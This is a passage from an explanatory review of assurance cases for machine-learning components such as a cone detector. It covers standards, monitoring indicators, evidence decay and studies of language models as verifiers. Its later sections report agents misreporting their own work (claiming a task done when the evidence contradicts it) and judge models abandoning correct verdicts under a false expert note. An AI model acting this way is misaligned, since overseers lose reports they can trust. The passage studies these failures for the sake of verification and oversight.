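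The reviewers also listed information they had not received. The published case included no model of the system, no full account of which teams would use it and for what, and no analysis of how serious its failures could be. They wrote that if the supporting safety analyses existed, they did not have access to them. This wording correctly records a gap without implying that the company had done no analysis.

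In practice, part of the burden still moved to the reviewers. They couldn't assess the case without a definition of severe harm, so they wrote their own, and they also judged for themselves how serious a failure might be. This allowed the review to continue, but the company could reject an unfavourable finding by saying it had meant something else.

The reply is weakest for systems already in use. If the cars are on the road and the rule is to withdraw a function only after a proven failure, critics have to prove the failure, often without access to the data. An expiry date returns the burden of proof to the developer, because permission ends unless new evidence arrives. The reason for the gap also matters. "Not tested, although a test would take two weeks" is a much worse entry than "tested with 2,440 cones, result too close to call", and a regulator can treat it more severely even though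 both have the same label.

### What the standards and the AI Act require

UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must consider, including faulty sensor data, biased training data and inaccurate simulations. The developer must argue that the risk is acceptable despite each of them. UL warns that the lists are incomplete and that its requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. A safety case that covers every listed topic may therefore still have gaps.

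An independent assessor has to check the safety case but may work for the developer's own company, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial 2021 guide by a principal contributor to the standard. The assessor mainly checks whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team judge its technical substance. Such a check is better suited to finding claims with no evidence than claims with weak evidence. The assessor's report states how far the developer has met the standard, but the developer doesn't have to disclose the safety case. The public could therefore learn that a car conforms to most of the standard without learning where the gaps are.

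ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 international specification for AI in road vehicles, also relies on an assurance argument, in which the developer has to argue with evidence that the AI system meets its safety requirements. If evidence is missing, the argument is incomplete, and the developer has to return to the data, the model or the tests, or change what the system is meant to do.

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider may put a high-risk AI system on the market. Under the text adopted in 2024, providers carry out this assessment themselves for most uses the Act lists as high-risk. Some biometric systems instead go to a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. If the evidence falls short, Annex VII allows the notified body to demand further evidence or tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests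 itself. It can also get access to the trained model if other means of checking prove insufficient.

The notified body then either issues a certificate or refuses it with detailed reasons. The Act has no third outcome, so a reader can learn only from the reasons whether the system failed or the evidence was missing. The remedy can still differ between refusals. If the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

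The cone detector would not go through this procedure, because the Act leaves cars mainly to the EU's vehicle approval rules. For systems that do, Article 46 allows a national authority to permit use before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The permission is temporary, and the assessment must continue in the meantime.

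## How does the assessment change once the component is in use?

A label describes the evidence on the day the assessor assigned it. Suppose tests supported the claim that the cone detector finds at least 94% of highway cones in daylight, and the carmaker then put the detector into its cars. The claim covers cones the cars will encounter in the future, but the evidence comes from a test that is getting older. When that evidence is no longer relevant enough to support the claim, the "supportive" label expires. The label then becomes "insufficient" rather than "refuting", because nobody has yet seen the detector fall below 94%.

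### Why a label can expire

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that a claim about a deployed system can lapse without an obvious failure. For the cone detector, this could happen in several ways:

- The environment shifts. Road crews start using a new design of cone that did not appear in the test images.
- The developers retrain the model. The new version finds more cones on average but misses more of those lying on their side.
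- An assumption stops holding. The tests assumed a correctly aligned camera, and a garage knocks it out of line while replacing the windscreen.

Herd and colleagues treat a goal with an attached assumption as a conditional claim. The claim "If the camera is aligned, the detector finds 94% of cones" may still be true after the garage visit, but it no longer applies to that car.

People can also loosen the safety measures themselves, which Denney and Pai (2024) discuss as practical drift in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. Operators relax a limit to improve performance, nothing bad happens, and they relax another. Denney and Pai compare this to keeping up with traffic that is over the speed limit, which is not always unsafe but carries more risk.

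A change to a component may invalidate only part of the safety case. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), an update that preserves a component's interface may need only local checks, whereas a change to the boundary between components may invalidate several claims. For example, if a new detector measured distance to the near edge of a cone instead of its centre, the team would have to recheck the braking software too. The team can trace these effects only if the safety case links each claim to its evidence and to the assumptions that evidence depends on.

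### Safety performance indicators

Somebody has to keep measuring to notice when a label no longer applies. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim and monitored during operation. Denney and Pai also specify an exposure, the amount of use that the measurement covers. An indicator for the cone detector might be "no more than two disagreements between camera and radar per 1,000 kilometres".

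*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains the two kinds of safety performance indicator in UL 4600. Lagging indicators record past events, such as crashes. Leading indicators pick up warning signs before serious harm occurs, such as a fail-safe that activates unexpectedly. The standard does not allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone.

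Waiting for incidents is a problem because an incident count is a lagging indicator, which rises only after something has already gone wrong. Waymo, for example, recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after at least 13 instances of cars driving into highway construction zones (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). The company also paused its freeway service (Miller, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, 2026).

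Pausing the freeway service restricts operation and updating the software changes the system, which are two of the responses that Ratiu and colleagues describe. Restrictions can range from a lower speed to grounding the whole fleet. The company should also revise its safety case and its indicators. If incidents occur while every lower-level indicator stays within its threshold, the indicators are giving too little warning. Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring for this pattern with a "meta-SPI".

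Under the UL 4600 definition, a breached threshold means that the claim is false, but the claim can also be false without a breach. An indicator that stays within its threshold is therefore supportive evidence only if it would probably have breached the threshold had the claim been false.

### The cone detector in a simulator

Herd and Heinemann attached an indicator to the claim about the cone detector's performance and ran the detector in CARLA, a driving simulator. For each frame, their monitor calculates the fraction of cones within a set distance that the detector missed, and counts the frame as a violation if that fraction is at least half. After every ten frames, the monitor converts the counts into an opinion, using the same formulas as for test results.

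| Window of ten frames | Successes | Violations | Opinion (b, d, u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violations | 10 | 0 | (0.83, 0, 0.17) |
| Three violations | 7 | 3 | (0.58, 0.25, 0.17) |

The uncertainty is 2/12 in both cases because both windows contain ten frames.

The method then updates the opinion about the claim in two steps. Cumulative fusion adds the new evidence to the old, and the refuting operator moves some of the resulting belief to disbelief. The amount moved is proportional to the disbelief in the window's opinion, so no belief is moved if the window has no violations.

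Suppose the claim starts at (0.85, 0.05, 0.10), the opinion from 17 successes and one failure, and the penalty moves a share of belief equal to the window's disbelief.

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the window | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| After a window with no violations | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| After three violations, evidence added | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| After three violations, penalty applied | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

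The penalty has the same effect as changing six earlier successes into failures. With it, belief takes five clean windows to return to 0.85, rather than one.

Herd and Heinemann report the same pattern in simulation. In one scene the detector missed several cones, probably because the cones partly hid one another, and belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly. They also compared three drives:

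- In a drive with repeated violations, an opinion that began with high belief and high uncertainty ended with less of both, and disbelief grew.
- In a drive without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell.
- In a short drive at night, some uncertainty remained because the monitor had collected too little evidence.

Herd and Heinemann conclude from the night drive that more data needs to be collected. They could not have concluded this from a monitor that reported only "alarm" or "no alarm".

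### An alarm or an estimate?

The penalty deliberately departs from Bayesian updating, which would just add the counts. Herd and Heinemann want a violation to have an immediate effect because it may call for prompt action, while a window without violations is only weak evidence of safety. This makes sense for an alarm, but the figure is no longer an estimate of how often the detector succeeds.

The result depends on the order of events. In the worked example, a window with no violations followed by one with three would leave belief in the claim at 0.64. The same two windows in the opposite order would leave it at 0.70. Adding the counts gives a belief of 0.85 in either order.

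The penalty also grows with the amount of earlier evidence. If Herd and Heinemann had not added uncertainty to the opinion from the 2,440 test cones, a single window with three violations would have cut belief from 0.96 to 0.72, under the same assumption about the penalty. That is the same as changing about 585 cones from found to missed, and recovery would take more than 1,000 clean windows. A team using this method should therefore also keep the raw counts and use them to decide whether the claim still has support.

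Herd and Heinemann also suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, so the system does not switch back and forth. This would prevent some false alarms but lose part of the speed the penalty was meant to provide.

### Ten frames are not ten independent tests

The method assumes that successive windows are independent. At ten frames a second, each window lasts one second. A lorry that hides some cones for five seconds could therefore cause three violations in each of five windows, which would lower belief from 0.85 to 0.29 in the worked example. Similarly, five seconds beside a row of easy cones would count as 50 successes.

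Whether errors persist depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception in automated driving, treats position errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame. An error caused by a reflective surface on an oncoming car will last as long as that car is in view. Missed detections can also persist, according to *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), because the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings.

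Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, calculate how much confidence an assessor can justify when failures may cluster. They find that assuming independence is sometimes, but not always, cautious enough. In some scenarios, a record with no failures justifies less confidence than one with a few. One plausible explanation is that isolated failures show that one failure does not set off a run of others, while a clean record leaves that possibility open. Herd and Heinemann plan to model the correlation between windows in future work.

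### What should count as a success?

The published pseudocode sets the share of missed cones to zero when a frame contains no cones, so that frame counts as a success. Ten frames of empty road therefore produce the opinion (0.83, 0, 0.17), the same as ten difficult scenes in which the detector found every cone. Driving for hours on roads without cones could raise the assessed confidence in the detector.

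A frame without cones can test for phantom detections but not for missed cones, so the monitor should leave it out when assessing missed cones. Suppose a window has six empty frames and four frames with cones, and two of those four are violations. The published rule counts eight successes and two violations, which gives an opinion of (0.67, 0.17, 0.17). Without the empty frames, there are two successes and two violations, and the opinion is (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). If all ten frames are empty, the result should be (0, 0, 1), which would leave the claim's opinion unchanged.

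The threshold can also hide failures. A detector that missed four out of ten cones in every frame would never cause a violation, so each window would raise belief in the claim even though recall was only 60%. The indicator can warn of sudden, severe failures, but a team has to count individual cones to check a 94% requirement.

Counting missed cones requires knowing where the cones are. The simulator supplies their true positions, but a car on a real road has no such list. It could compare the camera with radar, or use a cone it detects at 20 metres to check whether it missed the same cone at 80. Neither check would reveal a cone that every sensor missed at every distance. To estimate how often that happens, a carmaker would need people to label a sample of recordings.

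### From an indicator to the risk of an accident

Denney, Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases in 2015 to link monitoring to changes in the safety argument. In the 2024 version, Denney and Pai use ordinary probabilities to work out how new measurements change the risk of an accident.

In one example, an aircraft taxis along a runway using a neural network to estimate its position. Several barriers, or safety measures, keep it from running off the side. One barrier disengages the network when its position estimates become unreliable. In an invented set of 32 flight tests, this barrier worked 24 times, so its estimated reliability is 75%.

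Operators then relax the barrier to get more aircraft through, and it fails in four of the next ten taxi operations. Denney and Pai still judge it by the original standard, because the relaxed rule would hide the failures. With these counts added, Bayesian updating gives 30 successes in 42 trials, or 71%. They also raise the estimated probability that the runway markings are obscured from 5% to 6.7%.

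Together, these changes raise the estimated probability of leaving the runway from 1.60 to 2.39 in 100,000, which is 1.49 times the approved risk. The risk stays in the same broad category, so a table of categories alone would not show the increase. If the operators also relax emergency braking, the risk reaches about 15 times the approved level and exceeds the permitted limit, possibly before any aircraft has left the runway. Herd and Heinemann's opinion about a single claim does not provide this link to accidents, and they regard the two approaches as complementary.

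The example also shows why a breached threshold does not always refute a claim. Denney and Pai allow at most two failures of the barrier in ten operations. A barrier that still worked 75% of the time would exceed that limit in about 47% of ten-operation samples, and would fail four or more times in about 22%. Four failures are a reason to investigate, but they are insufficient evidence that the barrier has become less reliable.

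The calculation also seems to repeat the problem with empty frames. Denney and Pai count the other six operations as successes for the barrier, but their update for the runway markings treats them as visible in those six. If the markings were visible, those operations didn't test the barrier. Leaving them out gives 24 successes in 36 trials, or 67% instead of 71%.

In theory, the method represents each reliability as a distribution that shows how uncertain the estimate is, but the prototype software passes on only the averages. An estimate from 42 trials therefore looks as firm as one from 42,000. Denney and Pai plan to pass on the uncertainty too.

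### Separate estimates for each situation

The CUBICS method of Herd and colleagues keeps a separate opinion for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night. Developers can update these opinions with data from shadow mode, in which a component processes real data but does not control the vehicle. When the conditions are uncertain, the method divides each observation between the possible conditions. If there is an 80% chance of clear weather and a 20% chance of fog, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a miss to the count for clear weather and 0.2 to the count for fog.

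Herd and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data with known failure rates for eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates had moved close to the true rates, though they remained less certain for rare combinations. The simulation always identified the conditions correctly, so it did not test how the method divides observations among them.

On the real driving images, the combined opinions for bicycles, cars and trucks had about 15 to 25 times the uncertainty of the pooled opinions, which is similar to the result for the "people" class.

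However, evidence can refute a claim even when uncertainty is high. Herd and colleagues place fog at dawn or dusk among the situations where performance looks adequate but needs more testing. The detector found only five of 22 people in those conditions. If its true recall there were 65%, as it was overall, a result this poor would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 tests of this size. The evidence therefore refutes the claim that the detector meets a 65% recall requirement in these conditions, unless the 22 people came from so few scenes that the results were not independent.

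Errors in classifying the conditions can be serious for rare situations. Herd and colleagues moved some of the evidence from clear days into other categories and concluded that such errors mainly reduce the method's benefit, without making it overconfident. But under the method's formulas, moving just 1% of the results from clear days into fog at dawn or dusk would wrongly raise the expected recall there from 25% to 51% and cut the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030.

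The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, most of which would have little or no data.

CUBICS assumes a fixed failure rate within each situation and weights all evidence equally, regardless of its age. Suppose a detector found 9,600 of 10,000 cones when it was new, but only 800 of the latest 1,000 because the camera has deteriorated. The pooled recall is 94.5%, and its confidence interval lies just above 94%, so the evidence would appear to support a 94% requirement even though recall has dropped to 80%.

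### Letting old evidence fade

One remedy is to give old evidence less weight. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) presents a method for rating traders on the internet that multiplies the old counts of good and bad results by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding the new ones. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (Griebel, Müller and colleagues, 2020) instead uses trust discounting, which moves a share of belief and disbelief to uncertainty, to check an algorithm that tracks moving objects.

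The table applies both methods to the original cone test, with an invented factor of 0.9 a month and no new tests for a year. The last row shows the mistake of treating age as evidence of failure.

| Treatment of the old evidence | Opinion after 12 months |
|---|---|
| No discounting | (0.956, 0.043, 0.001) |
| Shrink the counts | (0.954, 0.043, 0.003) |
| Shrink belief and disbelief | (0.270, 0.012, 0.718) |
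| Move the lost belief to disbelief | (0.270, 0.729, 0.001) |

Nobody observed a failure during that year, so there is no reason to increase disbelief. The expected probability can also be misleading. With a base rate of 0.5, it falls from 96% to 63% when belief and disbelief shrink, even though nothing suggests that the detector has become worse.

The same factor has very different effects in the two methods. Shrinking the counts leaves the weight of 689 cones, while shrinking belief and disbelief leaves less than the weight of one. A team therefore has to decide how much a year-old test should still count in order to choose a factor. *Conservative, Proportional and Optimistic Contextual Discounting in the Belief Functions Theory* (2013) points out that different evidence may also need different rates. For example, the shape of traffic cones probably changes more slowly than the alignment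 of a camera.

Refuting evidence also weakens with age. A detector that failed its test three years ago and that nobody has tested since may now be labelled "insufficient", but that label does not clear it for use.

Gradually fading out older data works poorly after a sudden change, so Griebel and colleagues compare the opinion from the latest 35 measurements with the one from older data, and discard the older data if the two conflict too much. In their simulations, uncertainty rose sharply shortly after the measurement noise jumped, once the method had collected enough new data. A carmaker that has just installed new software can reduce the weight of the affected evidence the same day and keep the rest, without waiting for such a conflict.

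Herd and Heinemann suggest discounting for indicators that teams rarely update, but leave the details to future work. An expiry date is cruder, because the evidence keeps its full weight until that date and then loses all of it, though the owner of the claim at least knows when the next test is due.

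## Can language models label the evidence?

Somebody has to reassign expired labels, and a large safety case has many of them. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, mention an air-traffic control system whose safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. A team might want a language model to do some of this work. The model would read a requirement and the available records, then return "met", "unmet" or "unknown" for supportive, refuting or insufficient evidence. The decision about whether the car may use the detector would remain separate.

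Researchers have tested this mostly on public records, software and the results of computer tasks, where someone can establish the right answer. A claim such as "the test cones represent highway cones" rarely has an answer to look up, so these studies apply only indirectly to safety cases for learned components.

### Fixing the rules before the check

*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) studies AI agents that check records against an organisation's rules. In its example, a company accepts a report of a software vulnerability if the report has a description and either a severity rating with a curator-reviewed advisory or a link to a published advisory. An agent that finds no curator's review may accept the report anyway or give up without looking for the link.

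PRIME is designed to prevent both errors:

1. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the system fixes the combinations of checks that would justify each conclusion.
2. A separate program records each check as true, false, unknown or conflicting.
3. The program refuses any conclusion that has no complete combination behind it, and directs the agent to checks that could still complete one.
4. If the agent stops early, the program can run the remaining checks itself.

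Khosravi and Huo built 480 tasks from public records on software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. An agent that could see the rules and its own check results reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7% of them. In 67 cases it had already recorded a failed check on every route to its conclusion. PRIME reported no unjustified conclusions. The main model, Qwen2.5-32B, dates from 2024, so a current model might make fewer such errors unaided.

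PRIME's result of zero follows from the design of the test. The benchmark scored answers by the same rules PRIME used to decide which answers to allow, and ordinary code read the exact values from the records.

Refusing conclusions also lowered the agent's average score. Each task had three possible conclusions of increasing strength, and a justified one earned 33, 67 or 100 points. The average fell from 38.0 for the unrestricted agent to 30.1 with refusal alone, because the agent often stopped before it had enough evidence for a stronger conclusion. Directing it to useful checks raised the average to 45.5, and running the remaining checks raised it to 59.2, the highest possible on these tasks.

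The fixed rules and recorded checks are guaranteed to justify every conclusion PRIME reports if the program records results faithfully and writes its answers from fixed templates. For the conclusions to be true as well, the rules and check results must be correct. PRIME is certain to reach the strongest justified conclusion only if, in addition, the conclusions form a single order of strength, every check is exact and targets a known location, and the budget covers all the relevant checks.

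Two more experiments show what happens when the rules or checks are wrong. In one, a model wrote the rules from a US regulation on reporting clinical-trial results, but left out the deadline extensions for trials that file a certification. The program built from these rules drew 70 unsupported conclusions about 1,999 trials, and 55 of them involved such a certification.

In the other experiment, a model judged passages of text in place of some of the exact checks. PRIME then reported unjustified conclusions on 4.6% of 240 tasks, about the same as the 4.2% for the unrestricted agent. Requiring a second, agreeing judgement cut PRIME's rate to 0.8%, but added 1.2 model calls per task and slightly lowered the average score.

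For the cone detector, a program could check exactly whether the confidence interval lies above 94%. Deciding whether the test scenes resemble highways would still require judgement, and PRIME would treat a wrong judgement as a fact.

### Leaving a requirement open or calling it unmet

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an agent has completed a task on a phone or computer. Its verifier inspects the device, lists what the task requires and looks for evidence on each point. The agent's report that it has finished can't establish that a requirement is met. In one case, an agent that had to record one video reported success, but the phone's media store contained three new clips.

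When the verifier has access to the device, it can call a requirement met after one reading of stored data, but it needs two separate checks to call a requirement unmet. A safety assessor would have reason to object, since this makes support easier to establish than refutation. If the evidence does not establish either, the requirement stays "unknown", VeriCUA's word for insufficient. The whole task succeeds if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise the verifier abstains.

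| Tasks | Runs decided | Accuracy on decided runs | Accuracy if undecided runs count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | 82% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| Desktop computer | 78% | 88.7% | 79.5% |
| Scientific software | 70% | 91.6% | 86.4% |

Accuracy is higher on the decided runs partly because the verifier can leave difficult runs undecided. Someone still has to settle the other 18% to 30% of runs or accept having no answer for them.

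The last column shows the results when the third label is dropped and undecided runs count as failures. The published rates for the Android tasks are consistent with 74 runs, 33 of them successful. VeriCUA left 13 runs undecided, of which nine had failed and four had succeeded. Those four were the only successful runs it missed under this scoring. On scientific software, it recognised 60% of successful runs under the same scoring, while a simpler verifier that always gave an answer recognised 72.5%.

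The "insufficient" label can also disappear when the verifier has only a recording of the run. If the recording doesn't show whether the task was completed, VeriCUA's overall verdict is a quick judgement that a model made before the investigation. This happened on 23% of 715 web tasks. The individual requirements were still labelled insufficient, but the overall verdict didn't show this.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) chose a different default in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*. Their verifier, SAURON, must return "met" or "unmet" for every requirement. If it runs out of budget before reaching a verdict, it returns "unmet" with a marker showing that evidence was missing.

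The verifier examines both the final files and the record of what the agent did. In one example, an agent updated a spending report and replied that it was done. The report listed $1,147 in Amazon purchases, but the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48. A separate step checks a finding like this against its source before the verifier may use it. For findings that need interpretation, this step is a model call that receives only the finding and the cited passage.

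Sanayei and colleagues compared the verdicts with human labels on 2,586 requirements from 100 personal-assistant tasks. SAURON had an F1 score of 0.96, and the best competing verifier had 0.92. F1 combines the share of a verifier's "unmet" verdicts that were right with the share of unmet requirements it found. They also tested SAURON on 637 pairs of records, each containing one record with a planted fault and one without. It caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean records.

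The human labels had only two values, so the F1 score does not show whether the "evidence missing" marker appears in the right places. If a later program keeps the verdict and drops the marker, a gap in the evidence will look like a proven failure.

Defaulting to "unmet" is also not always cautious. Some requirements in the study describe bad behaviour, so "met" means the behaviour occurred, and the default treats an unsettled suspicion as unfounded. The same would happen if a team asked such a verifier whether "some of the test cones have wrong labels" and it ran out of budget.

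The wording of the requirements caused more disagreement between SAURON and the human annotators than the evidence did. Their labels differed on 65 requirements. In 48 of these, SAURON applied a stricter interpretation of the requirement than the annotators did, and only three disagreements were about what the evidence showed. A safety team using such a verifier would therefore need to write claims that leave little room for interpretation.

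A more detailed record can show why evidence is missing. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checks that refute a claim from checks that cannot be run in the available environment and checks that crashed. Its overall verdicts range from "verified" through "supported", "partial" and "unverified" to "refuted".

They used these verdicts to pick the best of five attempts at each of 36 programming tasks on which some attempts had passed and others had failed. A method got credit for a task if a passing attempt ranked first, even in a tie. Their method got credit on 30 tasks, against 24 for a judge that used the same model to give numerical scores. Ties are more likely with five verdicts than with fine-grained scores, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks.

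### One misleading sentence

A model may find the right evidence and still give the wrong label. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four models as judges of other agents' work on five data sets. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. After each verdict, Brown and colleagues asked the judge to assess the same work again, with one added sentence claiming that a domain expert had reached the opposite conclusion.

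The false note led a judge to reverse up to 40% of its correct verdicts. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached a new database, then deferred to the expert and marked the work as failed. In the two Claude models tested, 67% and 75% of the harmful changes followed this pattern, in which the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. Those two models also changed their verdicts more often when they investigated for longer, so telling them to investigate further might not help.

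A note that asserted a fault had much more effect than one that asked the judge to check for it. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

The best of four remedies was a warning telling the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts. With it, the judge changed 5% of its correct verdicts to wrong ones instead of 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of its wrong verdicts instead of 30%. Suppose a judge is right in 80 of 100 cases and then reads a note contradicting each verdict. It would end up right in about 72 cases without the warning and 78 with it. The warning therefore helps in this example, but it would help less if most notes were correct.

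A safety case contains many such notes. A supplier may state in its summary that the detector passed, and last year's record may already label the claim "supportive". A team can reduce the risk by giving the model the test data without these conclusions.

### Reviewing the argument

Yu and colleagues asked language models to review whole assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and put these in the prompts for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, but the models sometimes invented problems or wrote comments too general to be useful, and Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still needed. All four models are now old, so newer ones may write better reviews. The study rated reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, which does not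 directly measure how many of an argument's faults a review finds.

Models can also propose defeaters. Rohlinger and colleagues measured how far two experts agreed about 171 machine-written doubts, and also trained software to rate such doubts. The software achieved an average F1 of 0.84 against human ratings. It learned from doubts on which the experts agreed, so this score is weaker evidence of how well it rates doubts on which experts disagree. A high rating means only that a doubt is specific and reasonable, and somebody still has to check whether it is true.

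### What would a human reviewer catch?

The table gives examples from Brown and colleagues and from Khosravi and Huo. The last column is a judgement based on the examples, since neither study measured how often reviewers catch these errors.

| Failure | Example | Would a reviewer catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model overrides its own finding | It confirms that all 200 records arrived, then fails the work | Yes, by comparing the verdict with the reasons |
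| The model invents a requirement | It wants three "meaningful" editing macros when the task asked only for distinct, non-empty ones | Yes, by comparing the reasons with the task |
| The model stops too early | It gives 95% to an analysis of 12 invented employees and never counts the 300,024 in the real database | Probably only by inspecting the database |
| The rules are incomplete | They omit a deadline extension | Only by returning to the regulation |
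| The model misreads a document | The program records the wrong reading as a fact | Only by reading the document again |

A reviewer who checks only whether the cited evidence supports the verdict would miss some of the most serious errors, including cases where the model overlooked evidence and answered "insufficient".

The reviewer may also defer to the model, just as the model deferred to the supposed expert. To avoid this, the reviewer could assign a label before seeing the model's.

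Disagreements between a model's verdicts and a benchmark's labels can show which labels to check. Sun, Yu and colleagues found that VeriCUA's verdict contradicted the benchmark's official label in 81 of 814 recorded runs. A different model, given neither verdict, then judged those 81 runs. Its judgement matched VeriCUA's verdict in 51 runs and the official label in 20, and was uncertain in the other 10. The adjudicator was itself a model, but the result suggests that some of the official labels were wrong.

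### No direct test on a learned component

No published study appears to have compared a language model's labels for evidence about a machine-learning component with those of safety experts. The closest example is one of the doubts in Rohlinger and colleagues' study, which concerned the radar and machine-learning system in a car's cruise control. The doubt was that nobody had analysed how the system worked internally, so its failures might be hard to predict. The experts rated the reason as good but the description of the flaw as generic. Rating a doubt is a different task from deciding what a test result establishes.

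A direct test could use paired records like those of Sanayei and colleagues. Two reports on the cone detector might give the same hits and misses, but only one would include a note that the testers had filmed 244 cones ten times each. For a 94% requirement, that note should change the label from supportive to insufficient. In another pair, one test set would cover the full range of highway conditions and the other would contain only daylight scenes.

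Experts would first have to agree on the right labels, which may be difficult. The scoring should also count separately how often a model mislabels insufficient evidence as "refuting" and how often as "supportive", because the two errors have different consequences.
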